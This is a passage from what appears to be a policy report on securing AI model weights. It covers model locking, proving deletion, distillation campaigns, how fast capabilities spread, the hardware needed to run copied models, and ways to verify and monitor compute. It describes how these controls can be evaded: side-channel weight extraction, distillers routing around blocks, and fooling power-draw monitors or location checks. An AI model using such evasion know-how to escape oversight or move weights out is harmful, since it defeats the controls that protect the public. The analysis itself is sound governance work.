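5. Chips that the body has authorised decrypt the weights internally and run the model.

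Model locking differs from the confidential computing that developers can already buy mainly in who holds the key. A developer that encrypts its weights for its own protection can also decrypt them. Under model locking, a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators would decide whether to decrypt them.

Several parties could also share control. Cryptographers can split a key into, say, five parts so that any three can rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. Two governments that do not trust each other could each insist on holding a part that the key cannot work without. Neither could then release the model alone, but either could block a release that the other wanted.

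The hardware does not exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that the necessary research would take one to five years. They rate the method difficult to implement because chips would have to change. The secure processor would need a tamper-resistant casing, since the chip's owner has physical access to it and might try to break in. Governments would also have to require developers to use these chips for high-risk training, and inspectors would have to check that they did.

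Researchers have tried locks that do not need special chips, mostly on small image-recognition models. One approach scrambles the weights with a secret key, and another trains the model to work only on inputs that the key has rearranged. With either approach, a user's computer needs the key and usually the working weights to run the model, so a dishonest user can copy both. In some experiments, fine-tuning on a small part of the original training data restored much of the locked model's accuracy.

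Encrypting the developer's file does not lock readable copies taken earlier, and ordinary chips will run those copies without a key. The same applies to open-weight models that have already been published. To stop those models, ordinary chips would have to block unauthorised weights. This is a control on hardware, and it would have to cover chips that people already own.

A lock would be most useful against outside thieves and premature release, and much less useful if the developer were the threat. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop a developer from misusing its own model, because the developer can run the model on its locked chips while testing it. Barnett notes that it might also be possible to defeat the lock by extracting weights through side channels, such as the power a chip uses or the signals it gives off, and that a developer would find this much easier than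 an outsider would.

### Proving that a model is gone

Even when only the developer has the weights, deleting them is difficult because training leaves copies on many chips, as well as checkpoints, the saved versions that let a developer restart after a fault. Checkpoints from late in training may be nearly as capable as the final model, so deleting only the finished version achieves little. Developers also make compressed versions that are cheaper to run and fine-tuned versions for particular customers, and these would also have to be deleted.

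A careful developer might find and delete every copy, but it couldn't prove this to others. An inspector can watch someone wipe a drive and confirm that it is empty, but can't know whether copies remain on other drives. Barnett considers keeping tamper-proof records throughout training, which would at least list the copies that the system made, but a side-channel attack could extract a copy that is missing from the records.

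Arms control offers only limited help in tracing copies of weights. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rival states can agree to inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on each other's nuclear forces despite deep distrust. But those inspectors could count large objects that took factories and rare materials to make. Weights are so easy to hide and copy that inspectors could not rule out further copies by counting the ones they found.

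Locking could, in principle, make deletion easier to prove. Destroying the key would make every encrypted copy useless, including copies that inspectors had never found. A rival government that held an essential part of the key could destroy that part itself, and would not need to trust the developer. This would work only if the weights had been locked since the start of training, nobody had ever held them in readable form outside locked chips, and nobody had broken the lock, so it could not be applied to a model already trained on ordinary chips.

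Deletion without proof still reduces a developer's risk of theft, because fewer copies are left to steal. It is a much weaker basis for an agreement, because each side has a strong reason to keep a hidden copy and to suspect the other of doing so. Barnett therefore wants continued surveillance for attempts to move the weights out, as well as monitoring of the developer's inference. He adds that even this may not be enough, because someone could have taken a copy before the surveillance began.

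## Can a dangerous capability spread without theft of the weights?

Weight security, tracing and locking all protect the weights of one model. The main objection to relying on weight security is that another developer could train a different model with the same dangerous capability, and securing the first model's weights would then make little difference. A rival can do this by training on the first model's answers, learning how its developer built it, or doing its own research a few months later.

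### Training on another model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A company that wanted to distil a competitor's model would work roughly like this:

1. It starts with a model of its own that has finished pre-training.
2. It writes or generates a large number of prompts in the areas it wants to improve, such as programming.
3. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, including the intermediate reasoning if it can get it.
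4. It adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to produce the same answers to the same prompts.

Training tries to minimise the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over all the saved pairs, where *y* is the teacher's answer to a prompt *x* and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the student gives that answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that a stronger model supplies the examples that experts would otherwise have to write. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The student's weights differ from the teacher's, so the developer's signature can't identify it, although a planted fingerprint may carry over, as it did in Sun and colleagues' tests on small models.

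Distillation also requires moving far less data than copying the weights. At about 4 bytes a token, 10 billion tokens of answers take up 40 gigabytes, one twenty-fifth the size of a one-terabyte model. If a cap on outgoing data made copying that model take 2.7 years, the answers could get out in 40 days. The transfer would look like normal business, since customers pay for answers.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a public warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say,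 for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

American companies restrict access from China, so according to the agencies the firms use a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If one provider blocks them, their software automatically switches to another route.

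The details of the agencies' account call for some care. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it distilled includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, though DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. The Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. But *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also published evidence of such campaigns in February.

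Developers can make distillation harder. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that CISA and other agencies tell companies to look for, such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once. The agencies suggest giving suspected accounts less detailed reasoning or quietly switching them to a weaker model. Honest customers who look suspicious would also get worse answers, and the agencies say that the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such measures.

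The surest defence against distillation is not to sell access to the model, since outsiders cannot distil a model that only its developer can use. This gives a company another reason to keep a dangerous model off the market.

Anthropic judged in July 2026 that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's best, but not level with them or ahead. Anthropic has an interest in the question, because its models are being distilled and it wants the government to act. But the judgement is plausible, since a company can only start distilling a model once it has access to it, and by then the developer is usually working on the next one. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is also consistent with the judgement. The news site The Decoder reports that the model trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking tasks and could not complete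 the hardest stages of attacking flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, despite the Claude data that Moonshot allegedly used. It helped with the attacks that were within its ability, because its safeguards blocked none of them.

Staying a few months behind is a handicap in a commercial or military race. That lag is less reassuring when the concern is a particular dangerous ability, because a student model can be weaker than its teacher and still be capable enough to do harm.

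Distillation also weakens control of compute. Anthropic points out that distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch, so a country can build better models than its supply of chips would normally allow.

### Why methods are harder to guard than a file

A rival can also learn how a model was made. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report from July, extends RAND's work on weights to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These "algorithmic insights" include new network designs, ways to clean training data, and methods for getting better answers from a finished model.

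The report draws on consultations with 20 specialists and identifies 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories. Most also appear in RAND's list for weights, but six are new, including questioning former employees, drawing people out in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The report also sets out five security levels for insights, which add to the Security Levels for weights and correspond to the same five classes of attacker.

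Weights are hard to move because there are so many of them, and people rarely need to read them. Insights are small, and researchers need to read them. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A cap on outgoing data would not prevent such a leak. A company can keep its weights off laptops, but its researchers need to discuss their methods, write them down and turn them into code. Some ideas are also visible to anyone who uses the product. Once companies began selling models that reason at length before answering, competitors knew that the approach worked.

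The specialists worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal information at a conference or a party. They also thought even amateurs could use several of the methods, such as finding exposed passwords.

The main remedy is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that no single person can give away everything. At the second level, this only means sharing sensitive research with the teams that need it. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all work on the protected insights must happen at approved sites, and staff may have to accept travel restrictions or even live on site. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which compartments prevent. The specialists generally agreed that strong protection would have serious drawbacks, but disagreed about whether it would be worth it.

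Stolen insights can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, although they don't provide a working model as stolen weights do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before its publication could have made each of their own models much more useful.

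Using a stolen training method requires enough chips, data and engineers to train a model, so a criminal group could do little with one except sell it. Leaked know-how therefore mainly helps rival companies and states, although the capability can reach everyone else if one of them publishes the resulting weights. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

### How quickly others catch up

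Even if nobody distilled a model or leaked its methods, other developers would probably develop the same capability eventually. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long the public currently waits for a new capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index of capability, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

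How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag in hacking had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

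These figures include the effects of distillation and shared methods, so a developer that relied entirely on its own research would probably take longer. They also start from the release of a closed model, so if a company uses a model internally for several months before selling it, the public waits that much longer after training. But they exclude models that are never published, and a government could have a secret model much closer to the frontier.

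Catching up also takes less computation over time, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to reach the same capability. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that first took *C* operations to train needs *C* / *r*ᵗ after *t* years. Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. The low end agrees with Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who report that the computation language models needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

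Suppose a dangerous capability took 10²⁶ operations to train. The table shows what the same capability would need later at three different rates. The last column assumes chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, the original run would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

| Yearly fall in computation | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Chips for a 100-day run after two years |
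|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | about 3,200 |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | about 290 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | about 8 |

After two years, the highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to repeat the training run differ by a factor of 400. If the compute falls at the low rate, repeating the run still takes a large data centre that a government could find, but at the high rate it takes a single server that a government almost certainly could not find. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for a particular dangerous skill, because the estimates describe progress in general. Only people who know the new methods need less compute, so keeping the methods secret would slow the fall for outsiders.

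Algorithmic progress is as much a problem for controls on training hardware as for controls on weights. A government that bans training runs above a certain size has to keep lowering the limit as methods improve, and Barnett thinks the approach would probably fail if a single consumer graphics card became enough to train a dangerous model. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He argues that governments would probably have to restrict some of the research itself to hold AI development back for more than a few months.

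### How much time secure weights buy

If a company protects a dangerous model perfectly and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the protection has kept the capability from the public for four months, plus any time the company held the model back. By this measure, SL5 takes years to prepare but might provide only months of safety for each model. This is a serious objection to treating weight security as a permanent solution.

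The spread of capabilities without theft is a weaker objection to having weight security at all, because without that security the lag could be zero. The lag also depends partly on what companies allow. A developer that withheld its most dangerous models, watched for distillation and kept its methods secret might lengthen it considerably. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking suggests that dangerous skills can spread more slowly than general ability.

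A few months can matter a great deal to defenders, who have to fix software flaws before attackers find them. If companies gave each new model to defenders first, as Google is doing with Gemini 4 Argon, defenders would get a new head start with each model for as long as the lag lasted. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

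Biology is a harder case. Anthropic worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years at best, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. If a defence takes two years to build, a four-month delay provides a sixth of the time needed, and a head start on the next model doesn't make up the rest. Every other developer that reached the capability during those two years would also have to keep it from spreading.

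## How much hardware does it take to run a copied model?

Chip controls limit someone who has a dangerous model only if running it takes more hardware than that person can quietly obtain. The hardware needed depends on how much memory the weights take up and how much work the person wants the model to do.

### Fitting the weights into memory

An AI chip is fast only when the numbers it needs are in its own memory, so operators normally load the whole model into the memory of the chips that run it. The size of a model is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight because a byte has eight bits:

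size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 1 trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). One common server, Nvidia's DGX H200, has eight chips with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in all, according to *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer. The model fits on that one server and leaves 128 GB free. The chips need this memory to store intermediate results from every conversation in progress, so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word.

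Barnett says training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which is 1,250 to 12,500 times the eight needed to run a copy. He put the largest open-weight models at about 1 terabyte, but Moonshot released a bigger one, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists it as the largest open-weight release up to then. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, in early November. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3.

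At 8 bits per weight, K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes. Developers can shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which usually makes it less accurate. Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, according to *Kimi K3*, the description it published with the model. The table shows the size of four open-weight models at 4 bits per weight and how many of Nvidia's newer 288 GB B300 chips are needed to hold each one. The weight counts for the middle two models come from the newsletter Roo.

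| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits | B300 chips to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | about 1 trillion | 500 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 3 |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 5 |

These are minimums. Some parts of K3 need more than 4 bits, and a user on Hugging Face gives the actual size as about 1,560 GB, which takes six chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, specifies at least eight B300s or 16 of the slightly older B200s, and describes the model as barely fitting on one eight-chip B300 server. In Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, another user describes running it on two H200 servers.

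Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips with fast connections between them, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. That recommendation is for companies that want to serve many customers efficiently. Someone who only needs the model to work can manage with eight chips.

The connections between chips matter because chips that share a model constantly exchange results. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 combinations of server layout, network and software settings, and found that moving data between chips took 89 per cent of the time on average. Eight gaming computers in eight homes would therefore be a poor substitute for one server, even if they had enough memory between them.

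K3 can also run slowly without AI chips. It is a "mixture of experts", meaning its weights are divided into 896 groups and it uses only 16 for each token. Each token uses about 104 billion weights, or 52 GB at 4 bits. An ordinary server that can hold the whole model in main memory and read it at 500 GB a second could generate at most about ten tokens a second, and fewer in practice. That is enough for one user who can tolerate slow output, and a control that covered only AI chips would not prevent it.

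### How many workers a chip supports

Running a model once takes a different amount of hardware from running thousands of copies as a workforce. A "worker" here is one instance of the model working on one task. Workers can share a copy of the weights because the chips can calculate the next token for many conversations at the same time. Each added conversation uses spare memory and slows all of them down.

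Extra chips mostly let a model do more tasks at once instead of doing each one faster. The vLLM team generated 111 tokens a second for a single user on eight chips and 118 on 16. A software technique raised the speed on eight chips to 331 tokens a second by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and K3 check the guesses together.

Two published tests with many simultaneous requests give a range of two to eight workers per chip, counting each request as one worker. The cloud company Lambda ran K3 on 16 B200 chips with 32 requests at once, or two per chip. Each request had 8,192 tokens of input and 2,048 of output, and received about nine tokens a second, or roughly 400 words a minute. The technology company OpenZeka ran 64 requests at once on a single eight-chip B300 server, or eight per chip, and got about 1,800 tokens a second in total, or 28 for each request. OpenZeka's test used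 inputs and outputs of only 128 tokens, which are much easier to process than the long documents and logs that a working agent handles.

A third measurement is harder to convert. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives 6,083 tokens a second per chip on programming tasks, when each user receives 50 tokens a second. Dividing one number by the other would suggest about 120 workers per chip, but the larger number apparently includes tokens that the model reads as well as those it writes. If the model reads *r* tokens for every token it writes, the number of workers per chip is

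6,083 ÷ (50 × (1 + *r*))

Lambda's test had *r* = 4, which would give 24 workers per chip. An agent that repeatedly rereads a long record of its own work might read 100 tokens for every one it writes, which would give about one worker per chip. The two direct tests fall between these values, so two to eight workers per chip is a reasonable working range for a model of K3's size.

The next table applies that range to three amounts of hardware. The last column uses the rental prices SemiAnalysis lists for a B300, from $2.26 an hour at the largest cloud companies to $3 at retail.

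| Chips | Simultaneous workers | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 to 64 | $430 to $580 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 to 8,000 | $54,000 to $72,000 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 to 800,000 | $5.4 million to $7.2 million |

These workers can run day and night, all 168 hours of the week. A full-time job takes about 40 hours, so 16 workers cover the hours of about 67 employees. They may be faster or slower than people, depending on the task, and much worse at some tasks. They spend some of their time waiting for other programs to finish, which would let a server handle more of them.

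### Harms that need few runs and harms that need many

Someone who wants a model's help making a weapon needs only one copy running for a limited time. Suppose the project takes 10 million tokens, about as much text as dozens of long books. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3 at its release, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). At those prices, the project would cost at most $150 through Moonshot's service. Renting a server to run the weights privately, where Moonshot could not see the questions, would cost $18 to $24 an hour. The materials and laboratory work would cost far more than the computing.

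A single computer intrusion takes more computing, though still not much. AISI has allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured, an eight-chip server would process that many in about 34 minutes, for about $10. One attempt would take longer, because each step can start only after the previous one finishes, but the server could work on other attempts in the meantime. Even if every token were billed at K3's price for output tokens, the total would be $1,500.

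Even repeated failures would add little to the hardware needed. If an attempt succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, an attacker would need 100 attempts on average, which would take about 57 hours of the server's capacity and cost about $1,000 in rent. The obstacle is whether the model has the skill at all, as K3's failures on the hardest hacking tasks showed. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, but says the model still solves 81 per cent of the problems in a difficult hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

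Some harms, most clearly automated AI research, depend on a large workforce. Anthropic reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once in September 2026. At two to eight agents per chip, running that many on a model of K3's size would take 3,750 to 15,000 chips, which would rent for $200,000 to $1.1 million a day. Anthropic's models may be larger or smaller than K3, so this is only a rough comparison. AI research also needs chips to train and test the models that the agents design. A group with the same model but only one server could do little of this work.

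Mass fraud or propaganda falls in between. A campaign that wrote 10,000 tokens to each of 10 million people would generate 100 billion tokens. At OpenZeka's rate, one server would take 643 days, and 22 servers would take about a month. Renting the servers would cost roughly $280,000 to $370,000, which a well-funded criminal group or any government could afford. The campaign could also use a smaller, cheaper model for most of the messages, so hardware limits it less than it limits research.

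Controlling compute therefore works better against some dangers than others. Cutting a hostile group from 100,000 chips to 1,000 would remove 99 per cent of its capacity for automated research, but would barely affect its ability to plan one attack, which requires only one of the 125 servers it would still have. To prevent the attack, a government would have to control individual servers, and Barnett considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster so small that nobody would be monitoring it.

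### Ord's argument that heavy inference protects weights

The arithmetic so far assumes that a dangerous task takes an ordinary amount of inference, but it might take much more. Reasoning models can improve their answers by working longer on each question. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that if most future progress comes this way, stolen and open weights will become less valuable.

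He starts from earlier research suggesting that ten times more inference often improves results as much as three to ten times more pre-training. He turns this into a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model that used 100 times as much inference would perform roughly like one with 25 times as much pre-training. The hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude of inference, which count as 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training, and 10^1.4 is about 25.

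Ord then supposes that pre-training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while inference per task grows by a factor of 100. Several things follow:

- A company that finishes a model and turns its training chips over to running it can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks at once as it could if the same ability had come from pre-training.
- A thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says falls about fourfold each year. On the $78 million estimate for GPT-4 that RAND cited, the saving would shrink to about $5 million in two years.
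- The thief still has to pay for the heavy inference. Anyone using the model at the scale of today's leading services would spend much more on running it than its training had cost.
- People who download open weights face the same bills, so published models become less useful and also less dangerous.

Ord adds that the first AI systems to match human workers might cost more to run than the workers are paid. That would give researchers and governments some time to study the systems before they spread through the economy.

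For K3, the argument is strong when the harm needs many runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips that supports 200,000 to 800,000 ordinary workers would support only 2,000 to 8,000 if each task took 100 times as much computation. A criminal group with a few servers would have no useful workforce. The advantage would go to states and large companies, whose data centres a government can see.

Heavy inference requirements are a much weaker safeguard against harms that need only a few workers. Ord points out that users can adjust inference to the task, using 1,000 times the usual amount on a hard mathematical problem and the usual amount on everything else, and an attacker could do the same. With 100 times the usual inference, a task that normally takes one worker an hour would need 100 hours of work, but an eight-chip server running 16 to 64 workers could finish it in about two to six hours if they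 could divide it up. Inference scaling also helps most when answers are easy to check. An intruder can usually tell whether an attack on a computer has worked, whereas advice about making a weapon is harder to check without a laboratory.

Using more computation for inference could make a published model more dangerous than its developer expected. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with about 10²⁷. A developer that tested it with an ordinary amount of inference would underestimate what a determined user could get out of it. The main limit he sees is that current techniques often stop improving results beyond a certain amount of inference, although companies were quickly raising that amount. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), none of the main legal thresholds based on training compute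 places any obligation on inference, so they miss models that gain their ability this way.

### Has training stopped growing?

Ord was writing when employees of leading companies were telling reporters that larger pre-training runs had brought only modest gains. He presented the plateau as one possible scenario and said it was unclear whether growth had stopped or merely slowed.

Total training compute has since kept growing. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is 25 times as much, the same gain that Ord's rule gives for a hundredfold increase in inference. A large part of Grok 4's total went into reinforcement learning after pre-training, so pre-training alone may not have grown as fast.

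A thief who copies a model's weights gets the results of both pre-training and post-training, so it matters little for weight security which stage grew. K3.1 Pro has the same number of weights as K3, and the same number active for each token, but Moonshot used significantly more computation in post-training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from about 56 to 61 per cent, so someone with the new weights can do more with the same server.

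Ord describes how a developer can build the results of heavy inference into a model's weights. The developer lets a model work for a long time on many problems, then trains the next model on the best answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way. It played against itself, searching through many possible moves before each turn, and trained its network to choose the moves that the search had found. The improved network then guided the next round of search. The developer does this computation during training, and afterwards everyone with the weights benefits from it. If AI companies use much of their inference this way, stealing weights becomes more worthwhile, whereas Ord expects it to become less worthwhile when the heavy inference happens during use.

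Inference is also getting cheaper. In October 2026, three months after K3's release, Moonshot priced the more capable K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3. New hardware lowers the cost further. In vLLM's tests, a B300 handled mixed workloads for DeepSeek's models 10 to 20 times as fast as a chip from Nvidia's earlier Hopper generation.

A stolen model keeps getting cheaper to run, even though the best models available do not necessarily become cheap. K3 was much more expensive than DeepSeek R1 had been, because Moonshot did not sell it as a discount alternative to American models. If the cost of running a given model fell fourfold each year, the rate Ord gives for training, the hundredfold penalty for heavy inference would disappear in a little over three years. If the cost fell tenfold each year, the penalty would disappear in two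 years.

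## Can inference be controlled once copies are in circulation?

However cheap inference becomes, a copied model still has to run on a machine somewhere. This is the basis for the claim that compute is the only remaining point of control once weights are in circulation. Ansari makes a version of this claim, arguing that people who use a model through a cloud company are subject to its account checks, filters and records, but nobody supervises a copy on a private machine in this way. Ansari concludes that only hardware controls remain.

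Once copies are in circulation, governments can still prevent some harm without controlling compute. Someone who builds a weapon with the model's help also needs materials and a laboratory, and a hacker needs computers with unpatched flaws. Governments can restrict the materials and help fix the flaws wherever the weights have gone. To stop the model itself from running, though, they have to control the hardware it runs on.

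Controlling inference once copies are circulating depends on whether hardware is a chokepoint. New chips come from a few manufacturers, so they are much closer to being a chokepoint than chips already sold, which have many owners.

### Gathering chips where inspectors can see them

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training and research. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the processing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

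The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and on-demand inspections. It would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous access to the monitored sites, at least at first. The plan needs the cooperation of chipmakers, owners and nearly every government with a significant number of chips. Scher and colleagues expect that the two leading powers could persuade or pressure most of the others, but admit that the political will does not exist yet.

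The treaty's limit of 16 H100 equivalents suits training, which takes thousands of chips, but it would still allow someone to run a very large model. One Hugging Face user ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200 chips. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 but more memory, so that cluster would be exactly at the limit and legal. The treaty deliberately allows inference on existing models. But if a catastrophically dangerous model were already in circulation, Barnett thinks governments would have to monitor even small clusters.

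A lower limit would be awkward to write. Processing power is a poor measure because running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold it. A memory limit below the 336 GB that DeepSeek R1 needs would cover many ordinary company servers if it counted their main memory. If it counted only the memory on AI chips, it would miss those servers, even though they can run the model slowly.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight verification proposals and treats gathering chips as the basis for every other control. Seven of the proposals use on-site inspectors, while only four use verification mechanisms built into chips. Inspectors are available now, but most of the chip technology still needs development.

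### Confirming that chips stay there

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes ways to confirm a chip's location. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately, but the host country has to let foreign inspectors in.

The other way is to have the chip report its own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a private key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,200 km and the chip is at most 600 km away. The owner can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it appear closer.

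Location verification fails if someone extracts a chip's private key, because a different machine near the server could then answer for a chip on another continent. It also covers only new chips and old ones fitted with a second processor. Barnett wants chips to stop working unless they can prove where they are, because a smuggler could otherwise switch the feature off. That would require chipmakers to redesign their products and buyers to accept the new designs.

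Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be difficult to detect, and improvements in distributed training will allow many small sites to work as one. But even perfect tracking would show only where a chip is, and a chip at its registered location can still run a stolen model.

### Checking what the chips run

Inspectors could try to work out from outside what a chip is computing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which examines the electric current that chips draw, cites an earlier program that could tell training from inference and from unrelated computing with 97 per cent accuracy, on kinds of model it had not seen before. Such a program learns from examples, including examples of cheating, so it may miss a method of cheating that nobody anticipated.

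The 2026 paper tests a different approach, which records a chip's electrical current while it does its declared work, then flags anything that departs from the recording. This needs no examples of forbidden work, and the tests included training hidden beside genuine inference to use up spare capacity. But an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording could make the hidden work look normal. Honest work that nobody had recorded would also cause false alarms.

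Both methods are meant to detect hidden training. Enforcing a ban on a particular model is harder, because two models with the same architecture do the same calculations with different numbers. An approved model and a copy with its safety training removed would probably draw almost the same current.

Another tool would limit training but not inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting, say, 128 chips closely to one another while allowing very little data in or out of the group. The group could then produce text but could not usefully join a larger training run. At two to eight workers per chip, it could run 256 to 1,024 workers based on a stolen model of K3's size.

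*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes three ways regulators could restrict models directly: lists of approved models, lists of forbidden ones, and limits on size. A list of forbidden files would be easy to evade, because changing one weight gives a file a new hash. A list of approved files would block every altered version, including legitimate fine-tuned models that no one had approved. With either list, the chip would have to prove which model it was running, which the paper considers difficult because the companies that make AI hardware and software keep their designs private. Ansari's companion study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cites an assessment by Lennart Heim and colleagues that such detailed checks were not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data. The study adds that confidential computing is bringing these checks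 closer.

An alternative is to audit records afterwards. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and worked out how rival states might do this. Together with *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a cluster, their work suggests a procedure like this:

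1. The operator declares which models it runs and gives inspectors a hash of each.
2. Devices on the network cables record a fingerprint of everything that goes in or out.
3. Inspectors choose some of the recorded work at random.
4. A small cluster that both sides trust runs it again, and the inspectors compare the answers.
5. The inspectors add up the chip time that the declared work required and compare it with the time available.

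Repeating inference exactly is difficult because models usually choose words partly at random and chips may round numbers differently. The inspectors therefore need a record of the random choices and some tolerance for small differences. They also need a rule about which models are acceptable, because the fingerprinting method does not supply one.

Inference is harder to police than training because it needs far fewer chips. Suppose inspectors account for 99 per cent of the chip time in a data centre with 100,000 chips, leaving the equivalent of 1,000 chips unaccounted for. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, those chips would take about eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but they could start running 125 copies of K3 immediately. To rule out even one copy, inspectors would have to account for all but a handful of the chips.

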